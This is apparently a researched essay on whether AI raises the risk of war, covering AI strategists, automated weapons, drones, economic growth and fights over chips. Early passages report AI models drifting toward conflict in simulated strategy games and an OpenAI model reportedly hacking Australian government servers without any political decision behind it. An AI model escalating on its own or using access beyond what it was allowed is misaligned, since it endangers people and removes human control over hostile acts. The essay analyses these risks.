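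Models could still influence a government that never lets them decide anything. If a chatbot drafts five options for a president and two are nuclear threats, such threats may come to seem normal. Jensen and colleagues raise this danger and recommend that researchers study whether the models' tendencies change people's decisions.

### Faster decisions and human control

In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) imagines a future in which AI systems run much of the competition between states. He had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to each other's moves in several scenarios. The results suggested that AI strategists might trade dozens of moves a day, and that models could drift towards conflict even when they identified the danger. Human leaders might hesitate to take back control, because the other side's machines would keep operating at full speed. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because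 he used only a few models and scenarios.

More moves mean more chances for a mistake. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of provoking an armed response that nobody intended, two governments that make ten moves a week between them have about a 10 per cent chance of such a response that week. If their machines make 40 moves a day, the weekly chance rises to about 94 per cent. Small, frequent moves might each be less risky than one a diplomat planned carefully, but the risk per move would have to be about 28 times lower to keep the weekly chance at 10 per cent.

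A wargame with human players also suggests that automated weapons can make crises more dangerous. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND had experts play a conflict in East Asia in which both sides used many autonomous weapons. The speed of these weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. Because this was a single game, it illustrates how such escalation could happen but can't be used to estimate how often it would.

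Automated weapons have already made fatal errors. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait, killing three airmen. People also make fatal errors when they have only seconds to decide. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner it had mistaken for an attack, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Software might have identified the airliner correctly, so automation does not always make a quick decision worse, but the danger is greatest when nobody has time to question a wrong answer.

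One Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, did have time to question a warning. He was on duty in September 1983 when a system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He thought a real attack would involve many more, and he correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle when they met in Peru in November 2024. No inspectors verify these statements, and it would be very hard for one state to check how another had programmed its launch system.

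They also don't stop people from acting on false information. People made every decision in the case of the Chinese ship, and the false report still brought them close to boarding it. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 went further than a promise about launch decisions. It also committed the United States to keeping a human involved in every action critical to informing the president's decision. But the analyst who sent out the report on the ship was human too. Such a commitment protects against errors only if the human involved has the time and the means to find out that the machine is wrong.

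Some governments might still want less human control, because an automatic threat is harder to dismiss as a bluff. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) which suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible.

### An intrusion that no government ordered

An AI system could also commit a hostile act by itself. In late September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened in June. Cory Alpert argues in *What if an AI system started a war that no one wanted?* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the incident raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without a political decision behind them.

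Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese military network, China's government would have had to work out whether the United States had sent it. An American denial would not have settled the matter, because the United States would also deny an intrusion it had ordered. Payne's games include this problem. When the program made one side escalate by accident, the other side saw only the action, and some models used the accident to look dangerously unpredictable.

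How a government interprets an intrusion depends on what it already fears. Suppose China thinks it would find an American AI in its networks 60 per cent of the time if the United States were preparing an attack, and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. In a calm year, when China sees a 1 per cent chance that an attack is coming, finding one raises that to 11 per cent. In a crisis over Taiwan, when it already sees a 10 per cent chance, the discovery raises it to 57 per cent.

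If AI systems strayed into foreign networks more often, each intrusion would be less alarming. If the chance of an accidental intrusion were 20 per cent instead of 5, the estimate in the crisis would rise only to 25 per cent. But a state planning an attack could then hide its preparations among the accidents. A channel for reporting serious AI incidents, like the one the United States and China have agreed to open, would help most if governments used it in calm times, because each would then have a record of honest reports to point to in a crisis.

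### Cheaper force

Drones let a government use force without risking its own people. In the bargaining model, lower losses narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. The evidence on drones partly fits this. In survey experiments in 2015, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support the use of force if it involved drones instead of troops on the ground. But the experiments measured voters' views, and leaders may worry more than voters do about what the enemy will do next.

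Drones may also make leaders less likely to escalate after a loss. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave groups of national security professionals similar crises, in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone responded with less force. He calls this "remote-controlled restraint". If nobody dies, leaders feel less anger and less pressure to retaliate. A survey experiment and historical cases supported the result.

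Real incidents show the same contrast. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a drone that American officials believed was Russian, and little happened. The next month it shot down a Russian bomber, and one of the crew died. Russia imposed economic sanctions on Turkey and sent advanced air defence missiles to Syria. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Donald Trump called off a planned retaliatory strike, saying that the 150 deaths it might cause were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

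The restraint depends on the lack of casualties. When a drone launched by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A drone can also make a very risky attack seem manageable. In January 2020 the United States used one to kill the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, and Iran responded with the missile attack that came before the airliner was destroyed.

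The overall effect of drones depends on how many more clashes they cause. Suppose two states have two clashes a year between crewed aircraft, and each clash has a 10 per cent chance of leading to serious fighting. The expected number of escalations is then 0.2 a year. If the states switch to drones, the chance per clash might fall to 3 per cent, but if they fly the drones more boldly and have ten clashes a year, the expected number rises to 0.3. Lin-Greenberg's wargames are good evidence that the chance per clash falls, but they do not measure how many more clashes there would be.

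Uncrewed forces may also weaken deterrence. Players in RAND's 2020 wargame suggested that crewed forces may deter an attack better, because an enemy that kills soldiers can expect a response. A country that replaced its troops on an ally's border with robots might tempt a neighbour to test whether it would respond. Nearly all the research concerns drones that a person flies by remote control. If a drone instead chose its own target and killed the wrong people, the victims' government would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had intended it.

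### Hopes of a quick victory

Leaders may also start a war because they think new technology will make it short. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* gives examples from the 20th century and later. Germany's 1914 war plan relied on railways, and in 1941 Hitler sent troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. The United States expected helicopters and bombing to win in Vietnam, and precision weapons to make the 2003 Iraq war easy. Because of AI, a leader might similarly believe that a fast attack on an enemy's leaders and communications would end a war within days.

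In the bargaining model, such a mistake leads to war as follows. Suppose state A holds 0.6 of a disputed good and has a 0.7 chance of winning all of it by force. If A expects a short war with losses of 0.05, fighting seems worth 0.65, so it attacks or demands more. If its losses are really 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.4. State B could prevent the war by conceding a little more, but it has little reason to if it expects A's plan to fail.

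These cases are a biased sample, because they are mostly wars that went badly for the side that hoped for a quick win. But Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and Israel won in six days in 1967. The essay accepts that quick victories sometimes happen, and that some wars begin without any such hope. It does not count the times when a leader believed in a new weapon and kept the peace. It supports the modest conclusion that leaders with a lead in AI should distrust plans that need everything to go right at once. The war with Iran is a recent reason to doubt such plans, since killing Iran's supreme leader on the first day did not produce a surrender.

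### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

The American forces that nearly boarded the Chinese ship were in the region because of a war with Iran, which is not a great power. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats the risk that smaller conflicts lead to a war between great powers as the product of four factors: the rate at which smaller conflicts occur, the share of them in which great powers back opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that nobody defuses it.

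Suppose there are two new conflicts a year, great powers take opposite sides in 10 per cent of them, 5 per cent of those come close to a direct clash, and diplomats fail to defuse 10 per cent of those near-clashes. That gives an average of one great-power war every 1,000 years. If AI doubled each of the three percentages, the risk would be eight times as high, or one war every 125 years. These numbers are invented, but they show how modest changes at several points in the chain can multiply into a large one.

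Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records begin in 1946. India and Pakistan now have opposing great powers behind them for the first time. In Sudan's civil war, six outside states are involved, and Russian and American naval forces operate close to each other.

No proxy conflict in the Cold War led to a war between the superpowers. The paper attributes this partly to habits and conditions that AI could weaken. Leaders had hours to decide and could talk to each other directly, and each side had a good idea of the other's nuclear limits. A patron could also blame its ally for an attack and then quietly restrain it. If the ally is using the patron's autonomous weapons, the patron will find it harder to deny involvement. Fake videos and other disinformation could make leaders doubt what they hear in a crisis. Armies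 can also test AI weapons in small wars, which may speed up an arms race between the great powers that supply the weapons.

The paper predicts that, as AI advances, an increase in small conflicts will raise the risk of great-power war, but its ratings measure confidence in the direction of the change, not its size. The ratings also depend on the assumption that smaller states and armed groups will get capable AI, and the paper does not predict when. It does not estimate the risk of great powers going to war directly, rather than through a smaller conflict, so it cannot show which risk is larger. AI could also reduce the risk if it helped outsiders monitor a ceasefire or if the new weapons favoured defenders.

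## Do economic growth and new technology make war rarer?

Armed clashes between states have become more common in the past few years. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which many war researchers rely on, counted two conflicts between states in 2023 and eight in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). The eight include Russia's war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan, and the war between Israel and Iran. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, which uses the same data, also lists clashes between Thailand and Cambodia and between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

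Many political scientists think that countries fight less as they grow richer. If they are right, AI could reduce the number of wars by speeding up growth, even if it never produced the enormous abundance that Drexler imagined. But the world is richer than ever, and conflicts between states are rising. Growth may therefore do less for peace than these political scientists think, or other factors may be outweighing its effect.

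### Whether war has declined

Not all eight conflicts were wars. According to notes by the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, UCDP counts a conflict once fighting kills 25 people in a year, and calls it a war only above 1,000 deaths. In 2025, 65 conflicts had a state on at least one side, and 13 of them were wars.

Conflicts involving a state caused about 153,000 battle deaths in 2025, according to Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*. The war in Ukraine accounted for 94,700 of them. PRIO's press release gives a higher total of 245,000 deaths because it also counts about 76,500 civilians whom armed groups or governments killed deliberately and about 14,500 people who died in fights between groups such as drug cartels.

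Deaths from organised violence vary greatly from year to year because a few wars account for most of them. Organised violence of all kinds killed almost 75,600 people in 2019 (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020, *Organized violence, 1989–2019*). It killed 310,000 in 2022 and 154,000 in 2023 (Davies, Engström and colleagues, *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*). The apparent trend therefore depends on which years are compared, since deaths roughly quadrupled from 2019 to 2022 and then fell by about half in 2023.

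The best-known case for a long-term decline in war is *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) by the psychologist Steven Pinker. For wars between states, his evidence is the "long peace" since 1945, in which great powers have not fought each other and developed countries have rarely done so. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker describes this as a fact about the past, not a forecast. He gives reasons to think it was more than luck: wars among these countries fell almost to zero, conquest nearly disappeared, and states cut conscription and spent a smaller share of their income on their armed forces.

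Russia's invasion of Ukraine weakened the argument that trade helps keep the peace. Pinker had listed trade between states among the supports of the long peace (Darwinian Conservatism, 2022), yet Russia invaded while it was supplying more than 40 per cent of the European Union's imported gas. Pinker told the Financial Times that he had thought conquest "had gone the way of human sacrifice and slave auctions" and had revised his view of its appeal to leaders (Mance, 2022, *Steven Pinker*). He still thinks the forces that reduced war are at work.

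The computer scientist Aaron Clauset asks whether the long peace is unusual enough to show that anything changed. This is hard to judge because the sizes of wars vary far more than most things people measure. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines a United States in which people's heights vary as much as war deaths do, with the same average as today. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and might conclude that giants had died out. A long run of small wars could likewise lead people to conclude, wrongly, that large wars had ended.

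Large wars between states were less frequent from 1940 to 2003 than before, but the drop could be due to chance. Clauset used a standard list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. If the danger had stayed at the average for the whole record, one large war every seven and a half years, a 64-year period would contain about eight and a half on average, and five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. That 15 per cent applies to a period chosen in advance, but people noticed this one only after it had happened, and a quiet period could have started at many other dates in the two centuries. When Clauset simulated the whole record with an unchanging level of danger, 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained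 a period at least as quiet as the real one.

This does not show that the danger has stayed the same. Clauset estimates that the calm would have to last about another hundred years before we could use these statistics to tell a real change from luck. He told Nautilus, in *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, that alliances and trade may well be reducing the risk by an amount too small to detect so far.

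The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a gloomier conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found that, leaving aside the two world wars, the rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide*, 2019). He worried most about how easily wars grow. He estimated that if the world keeps having 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 per cent chance that at least one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 per cent of humanity in battle, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019).

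Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Clauset uses the number of wars, while Braumoeller adjusts for the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight each other, because more states mean more chances for war. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, which raised the number of possible pairs from 1,275 to 18,528. The same number of wars would therefore be almost 15 times rarer per possible pair, even though most of the new pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, were never going to fight.

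The standard list of wars may also be faulty. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, object that it includes early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, a period of constant colonial conquest, which makes the 19th century look too peaceful. They instead used a list of 252 conventional wars.

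| | Clauset | Spagat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wars counted | 95 between recognised states, 1823–2003 | 252 conventional wars, 1800–2011, including some with no state on one side |
| Smallest war | 1,000 battle deaths | 500 battle deaths |
| Test | How often would constant danger produce a period as quiet as 1940–2003? | Would the rate of war before 1950 produce as few wars as there were afterwards? |
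| Result for all sizes | No sign of change in how often wars start | 49 wars after 1950 where the old rate predicts about 82; chance of this under 0.01% |
| Result for larger wars | A period this quiet appears in 62% of simulations | 28 wars where the old rate predicts about 40; chance of this about 3% |

Spagat and colleagues make a strong case that conventional war as a whole became rarer. Their evidence is weaker for the largest wars, which matter most in any contest between the United States and China, and they accept that their tests would often miss a real decline in these wars because they are so rare. Their data also end in 2011. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, published in July 2020, 19 months before Russia invaded Ukraine, Reiter (2020) noted that the world had gone 17 years without a clear war between states, the longest such period since before Napoleon.

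A decline in war would not by itself show that wealth was responsible. Spagat and colleagues trace the change around 1950 mainly to the Korean War, from which the superpowers learned that overturning the status quo by force was very risky and that they could keep a war limited. They also credit UN peacekeeping and the end of colonial wars. To find out whether growth matters, researchers have to compare rich and poor countries.

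### The capitalist peace

The political scientist Erik Gartzke is the best-known supporter of the idea that markets and prosperity bring peace. In *Economic Freedom and Peace* (2005), he wrote that prosperity is necessary for stable democracy and sufficient to produce peace.

Conquest pays less in a modern economy, though the historical evidence is mixed. A king who seized a province in 1700 got its fields, and the peasants kept farming them. A state that seized California's software industry would get its offices, but many of the programmers would leave or refuse to work. However, Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) shows that Nazi Germany extracted huge sums from occupied France and the Netherlands, because factory workers need wages and cities are easier to police than forests.

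Trade and foreign investment make war more expensive, and they also let governments show how willing they are to fight. Suppose a president threatens to fight over an island, and share prices drop by a tenth as investors pull their money out. If the president repeats the threat anyway, the rival government learns that it is probably not a bluff. Accepting the fall in prices shows resolve in the same way as the costly steps on Fearon's list, such as mobilising troops.

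Countries that share an economic system also come to want similar things. Two states that both profit from open sea lanes, for example, have less to fight about than if one wanted to close them.

Gartzke tested these ideas in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), using pairs of states between 1950 and 1992. He examined whether a pair had a militarised dispute, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. He measured development by income per head, openness by how few restrictions a country placed on money crossing its borders, and shared interests by how similarly two states voted at the UN. When he added these measures to the analysis, the apparent effect of democracy on peace was no longer statistically significant.

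The summary of the volume that contains Gartzke's 2005 chapter put the effect of economic freedom at about 50 times that of democracy. That number exaggerates the finding, because the estimated effect of democracy was close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large result. In one more modest estimate, for pairs of developing countries, raising the poorer country's income per head from 3,000 to about 6,000 dollars cut the likelihood of a dispute by almost 20 per cent, for example from 5 per cent to about 4.

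The political scientist Håvard Hegre found in *Development and the Liberal Peace* (2000) that trade was linked to peace mainly between countries that were both developed. He argued that holding territory gets more expensive as economies become more complex, so developed states have more reason to buy what they want than to seize it. A poor country may still gain from seizing a neighbour's mine, even if it trades heavily.

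### Why countries in the middle may fight most

Growth may make a poor country more warlike before it makes it more peaceful. Charles Boehmer and David Sobek (2005), in *Violent Adolescence*, found that the risk of armed disputes with other states was lowest for very poor and very rich states and highest for those in between. They argue that a very poor state may want a neighbour's land but cannot equip an army to take it, while a rich state could take the land but seldom wants it because its economy relies on services and commerce. States in between both want land and are able to fight for it.

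Some invented numbers show how this produces a curve. Suppose 90 per cent of poor states want to press a claim but only 10 per cent can, so 9 per cent do. Among middle-income states, 60 per cent want to and 60 per cent can, so 36 per cent do. Among rich states, only 10 per cent want to and 95 per cent can, so about 10 per cent do. Growth raises the ability to fight and lowers the wish to, and the risk is highest where both are moderate.

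Rich states fight less often to take land and more often to make other governments change their policies, according to *To conquer or compel*, a model that Gartzke built with the economist Dominic Rohner. The American war with Iran fits this pattern, since the United States made no attempt to annex the country. If AI makes a few countries far richer, they may become less likely to annex their neighbours and more likely to bomb distant countries whose governments' policies they dislike.

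### Rival explanations for peace among rich states

Democracy is the main rival explanation. *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) studied the years 1885 to 1992 and focused on democracy, economic interdependence and membership of international organisations. Dafoe (2011) re-examined Gartzke's analysis and found that democracy became statistically significant again after reasonable changes to the model. The two explanations are hard to separate because most rich market economies are also democracies. Rich autocracies with open markets, such as Singapore, could help to tell them apart, but there are too few to settle the matter.

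Alliances may also explain part of the pattern. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in 1995 that democracies stayed at peace with each other after 1945 because they faced a common enemy in the Soviet Union. Most of the rich market economies in Gartzke's data were American allies or friends during the Cold War. France and West Germany may have stopped fighting because they grew rich, because they were both democracies, or because American troops were stationed between them and the Soviet army.

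Many of these countries also had nuclear weapons or American nuclear protection. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that war was much less likely between two states that both had nuclear weapons. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-analysed the data in 2015 and found no significant difference. The evidence is limited because few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons.

Peace could also cause wealth, since war destroys factories and merchants avoid ports that may soon be attacked. Statisticians have tried to separate the two effects with models in which trade and conflict affect each other. Some found that trade did not reduce conflict in these models, but in 2010 Hegre, Oneal and Russett found that it did once they properly accounted for countries' size and distance from each other.

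Another limit of these studies is that they count militarised disputes rather than wars, because wars are too rare for reliable statistics. Most of these disputes kill nobody, and a navy's warning shot counts as one. Using disputes makes sense if the things that prevent warning shots also prevent wars, but Clauset and Braumoeller's work suggests that what turns a small war into a huge one may have little to do with what started it.

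### Overtaking

Growth also changes the balance of power, because countries grow at different speeds. In 1958 the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed what became known as power transition theory. He argued that peace is most secure when one country is clearly the strongest, and that war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing rules catches up with the leader.

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) on leading powers since 1860. War broke out in five of the ten cases in which one power overtook another, and in none of the ten cases without an overtaking. The cases overlap, however, because each world war involved several pairs of powers. Graham Allison of Harvard counted 16 rising powers over 500 years and concluded that 12 of the rivalries had ended in war. Critics have pointed out that the total depends on which rivalries he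 chose to include. The link between equal strength and war may also have another explanation. Neighbouring states tend to be founded around the same time, with similar resources and unsettled borders, and may fight over those borders.

Overtaking does not have to lead to war. The American economy passed Britain's in the 1870s, and the two countries became allies. Organski would say the United States was mostly satisfied with the world Britain had built. The theory therefore depends on knowing whether a rising state is satisfied, which is easier to judge afterwards than beforehand.

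### Trade expectations and Germany before 1914

Dale Copeland, another political scientist, thinks that the amount of trade between two states matters less than the trade their leaders expect in future. His *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) covers great-power rivalries from 1790 to the end of the Cold War. A state that depends on foreign food, ore or oil has much to lose if its partners cut it off. This dependence gives its leaders a reason to keep the peace if they expect trade to continue, but a reason to fight before their state grows weaker if they expect to lose access.

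Suppose a state gains 10 a year while trade continues but loses 8 a year if trade stops, because it has closed the farms and mines it would then need. Suppose also that a war to seize supplies would be worth 3 a year after losses.

| Leaders' estimate of the chance that trade continues | Expected value of peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.2 | Peace |
| 70% | 4.6 | Peace |
| 61% | 3 | Either |
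| 50% | 1 | War |

The volume of trade is the same in every row, and only the leaders' expectations differ. This may be why studies that measure trade alone disagree about whether it brings peace. Katherine Barbieri, for example, found in 1996 that states with very close trading ties were more likely to have armed disputes between 1870 and 1938. Oneal and Russett found the opposite for a longer period.

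Germany before 1914 is the most famous test of these theories. Its economy was growing fast, and by 1913 it made more than twice as much steel as Britain, its largest customer. In 1909 the writer Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable because modern economies were too closely connected, but Britain and Germany were at war five years later.

Copeland's explanation is that German leaders expected their country's access to foreign markets and raw materials to get worse. Russia, France and the United States had high tariffs. In 1903 the British politician Joseph Chamberlain began a campaign for tariffs that would favour the British Empire over outsiders. Germany had few colonies and needed imported iron ore, oil and food, so its leaders feared being shut out of other powers' empires.

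Critics reply that foreign markets had not closed to Germany as feared. German exports more than doubled between 1900 and 1913, and British voters rejected Chamberlain's tariffs in the 1906 election. In July 1914 German leaders talked far less about trade than about Russia's army and railways, which they thought would make Russia too strong to beat by about 1917. That supports the older explanation that Germany fought a preventive war.

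Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu made a different objection in 2012. They argued that the countries with the closest economic ties, such as Britain, France and Germany, had settled their earlier crises. The 1914 crisis began among states with weaker ties, first Austria-Hungary and Serbia and then Russia. On this account, trade did restrain the states that traded most, but their alliances drew them into the war anyway. This fits the order of events, but it does not explain why Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary instead of holding it back.

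Japan in 1941 fits Copeland's theory better. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil and cut it off that summer, and Japan attacked four months later. But the United States imposed the embargo because Japan was already conquering China and had moved into Indochina, so Japanese aggression led to the loss of trade, which then helped cause more aggression.

### Conflict short of war

Counts of battle deaths may also miss part of the conflict between states. A hacker who shuts down a port or an agent who burns down a warehouse can do serious damage without killing anyone, and UCDP would not count it. Some of the apparent decline in war could be a shift to these other kinds of conflict. Researchers have begun to count them, but the records are much worse than for war.

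| Kind of conflict | What researchers have counted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found 111 incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011, involving 20 of 126 pairs of rivals | Victims hide breaches and attackers deny them |
| Sabotage | CSIS counted 34 suspected Russian attacks in Europe in 2024, up from 12 in 2023 and three in 2022 | Investigators may wrongly blame a foreign state for an accident or a crime |
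| Economic sanctions | Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues listed 729 sanctions between 1950 and 2016 | Governments announce sanctions, so the list is fairly complete, but success is hard to judge |

Most of the incidents did little damage, and the states' restraint surprised Valeriano and Maness. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared cyberattacks with fighting in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2016, and found little sign that either affected the other. These studies predate AI systems that can find software flaws by themselves, so they may be a poor guide to how much damage hackers could do now.

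Cyberattacks may replace war or lead up to it. A government that can punish a rival by hacking its banks has an alternative to bombing. But Russia hacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges, and Israel and the United States still bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. In both cases, cyberattacks failed to settle the dispute. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, because it is hard to count the wars that governments avoided by using milder weapons.

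Sanctions can make war more likely by changing what a state expects from trade. The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that the threat of blockade in the 1930s encouraged Germany, Italy and Japan to seize territory that would make them self-sufficient. Sanctions also often fail. In an influential study, the economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of sanctions at least partly successful, but when Robert Pape reviewed their 40 successes in 1997, he accepted only five.

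### What carries over to growth from AI

Some of the reasons rich countries fight less should apply whatever makes them rich. A government that threatens war will still frighten investors, and companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres have a lot to lose from missiles. Rich states will still need their neighbours' farmland less. But the evidence comes from growth that took decades, spread to many countries and depended on workers, and AI could change all three.

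The speed of growth changes its peaceful and dangerous effects in different ways. Suppose a rising state's economy is 60 per cent the size of the leader's. If it grows by 5 per cent a year and the leader by 2, it catches up in about 18 years, which gives diplomats time to adjust. If AI lets it grow by 30 per cent a year while the leader grows by 3, it catches up in just over two years. Fast growth could also shorten the time that countries spend in Boehmer and Sobek's dangerous middle range. A country growing by 5 per cent a year needs 47 years to raise its income tenfold, and one growing by 30 per cent needs about nine. But the changes that make rich countries less interested in land, such as the move into services and new attitudes to war, may take longer than nine years even if incomes rise that fast.

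How widely AI's gains are spread matters because the research suggests that both countries in a pair need to be rich for war between them to become less likely. Gartzke's openness measure uses the score of the less open country, and the estimate for developing states uses the income of the poorer one. If AI multiplies American or Chinese incomes by ten while incomes in Pakistan and Ethiopia stay the same, most pairs of states will be no closer to the condition that researchers link to peace. If the gains go mainly to the United States and China, both would be rich, but each would also have reason to watch for the other pulling ahead. The statistics are averages over thousands of pairs of states, so they are a weak guide to one unusual pair.

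AI could also weaken the link between a government and its workers. Rich countries have tended to put a smaller share of their people in the military because high wages make soldiers expensive. Their governments also depend on taxing people who would suffer in a war and can vote against it. A government that earned most of its income from machines would look more like an oil state. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found in *Petro-Aggression* (2013) that oil states were more likely than others to get into armed disputes, especially when revolutionaries had taken power. He attributed this partly to oil money freeing leaders from political opposition at home. If AI income had the same effect, growth could make a country richer without making its leaders more cautious. A democracy that taxed its AI companies and shared the money widely might avoid this, as Norway has with oil.

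Conquest might also become more profitable. The occupiers Liberman studied needed factory workers to cooperate, but robots do not strike or join a resistance movement. However, the owner could wipe the robots' software before retreating, so the value of a captured factory would depend on whether the invader could run it with its own AI.

AI could increase or reduce trade. If machines let a country make most goods at home, it would lose less by breaking with its suppliers, so a war would do less damage to its economy. Countries that depend on exporting goods made with cheap labour would lose customers. In Copeland's theory, expecting to lose trade matters more than the loss itself, so a government that foresaw this in 2027 might become more aggressive while its exports were still growing.

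## Will states fight over chips, chip factories and data centres?

Copeland's theory implies that a state becomes more dangerous when its leaders expect to lose essential supplies. The United States and China both now have that worry. Chinese AI developers want more advanced chips than they can buy or make. American makers of cars and missiles need rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose supply China dominates. Since 2022, each government has restricted exports to the other country.

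Whether a quarrel over chips, chip factories or data centres could lead to war depends partly on which of them is at stake. An army gains from capturing something only if it still works afterwards. A state can also hurt a rival by refusing to sell something the rival needs, or by destroying it, and the harm lasts until the rival finds a replacement.

Suppose a group of factories is worth 100 in working order, and an invader has a 5 per cent chance of capturing it in that condition. The factories then add only 5 to the expected value of conquest. A country that depends on them could lose up to 100 if they were destroyed, so the threat to destroy them is worth far more than the chance of capturing them. If that country could rebuild them in a few months, even the threat would be worth little. The table gives rough answers for six things that AI developers need.

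| Resource | Could an army seize it in working order? | Could a state deny it to a rival? | How fast could the rival replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, since 10,000 of them fit on about ten lorries | Partly, because of smuggling and rented access | Slowly, as China's own production shows |
| Taiwan's chip factories | Probably not | Yes, by blockade or bombing | Many years |
| Chipmaking machines | Yes, but the maker's engineers keep them running | Yes, because few companies make them | Over a decade for the most advanced |
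| Data centres | Yes, if the owner does not wreck them first | Yes, by bombing | A year or more |
| Electricity | Yes, but only for use nearby | Yes, by bombing | Weeks for a power line, years for a large plant |
| Rare earths | Mines yes, refineries less easily | Yes, by refusing export licences | Several years |

### Oil wells and occupied factories

Oil is the best-studied precedent. In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), the political scientist Emily Meierding examined the conflicts most often called oil wars and concluded that states very rarely start a major war to take oil. Invasions damage wells, local people resist, other states impose sanctions, and foreign companies hesitate to invest in captured fields. She thinks Japan's seizure of the Dutch East Indies in 1942 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 came closest to being oil wars, and that in both cases leaders feared for their own survival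 and had run out of alternatives.

Neither Japan nor Iraq gained much from the oil fields it seized. The Dutch wrecked many wells before they surrendered, but Japanese engineers restored output to about three-quarters of its pre-war level by 1943. American submarines then sank so many tankers that Japan ran short of fuel. Iraq could not sell Kuwait's oil because of a UN embargo, and its army set fire to more than 600 wells as it left.

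In *Fueling the Fire* (2013), Jeff Colgan estimated that between a quarter and a half of wars between states since 1973 had some connection to oil. He lists eight routes from oil to war, and conquest is only one of them. States also fight to stop a rival from dominating the oil market, as the United States did after Iraq took Kuwait, and to control shipping lanes and pipelines. Countries that want to please an oil supplier may refuse to join others in restraining it. Colgan and Meierding disagree less than their titles suggest, because she asks about wars to possess oil and he asks about every way oil can contribute to a war.

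Colgan's indirect routes to war seem more likely than conquest to apply to compute. A state that gained control of most of the world's AI chips would alarm other states, as Iraq did in 1990, even if it had taken the chip factories for other reasons.

Peter Liberman's evidence on occupied France and the Netherlands is the best argument that conquering factories can be profitable, but it concerns a ruthless occupier. How much an occupier can extract depends heavily on its ruthlessness, as France found when it occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923 to collect coal it was owed. Miners and railwaymen stopped work, and deliveries collapsed until the German government gave up the resistance that autumn. An occupier can instead carry the factories away. The Soviet Union dismantled perhaps a third of the industry in its zone of Germany after 1945, but much of the machinery rusted on railway sidings.

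A chip factory would be harder for an occupier to run than a coal mine because it needs regular deliveries of chemicals and spare parts from several countries. Its engineers could also ruin months of production with small errors that the occupier might never trace. Occupied western Europe had a milder version of the supply problem when the Allied blockade cut off imported raw materials and industrial output fell.

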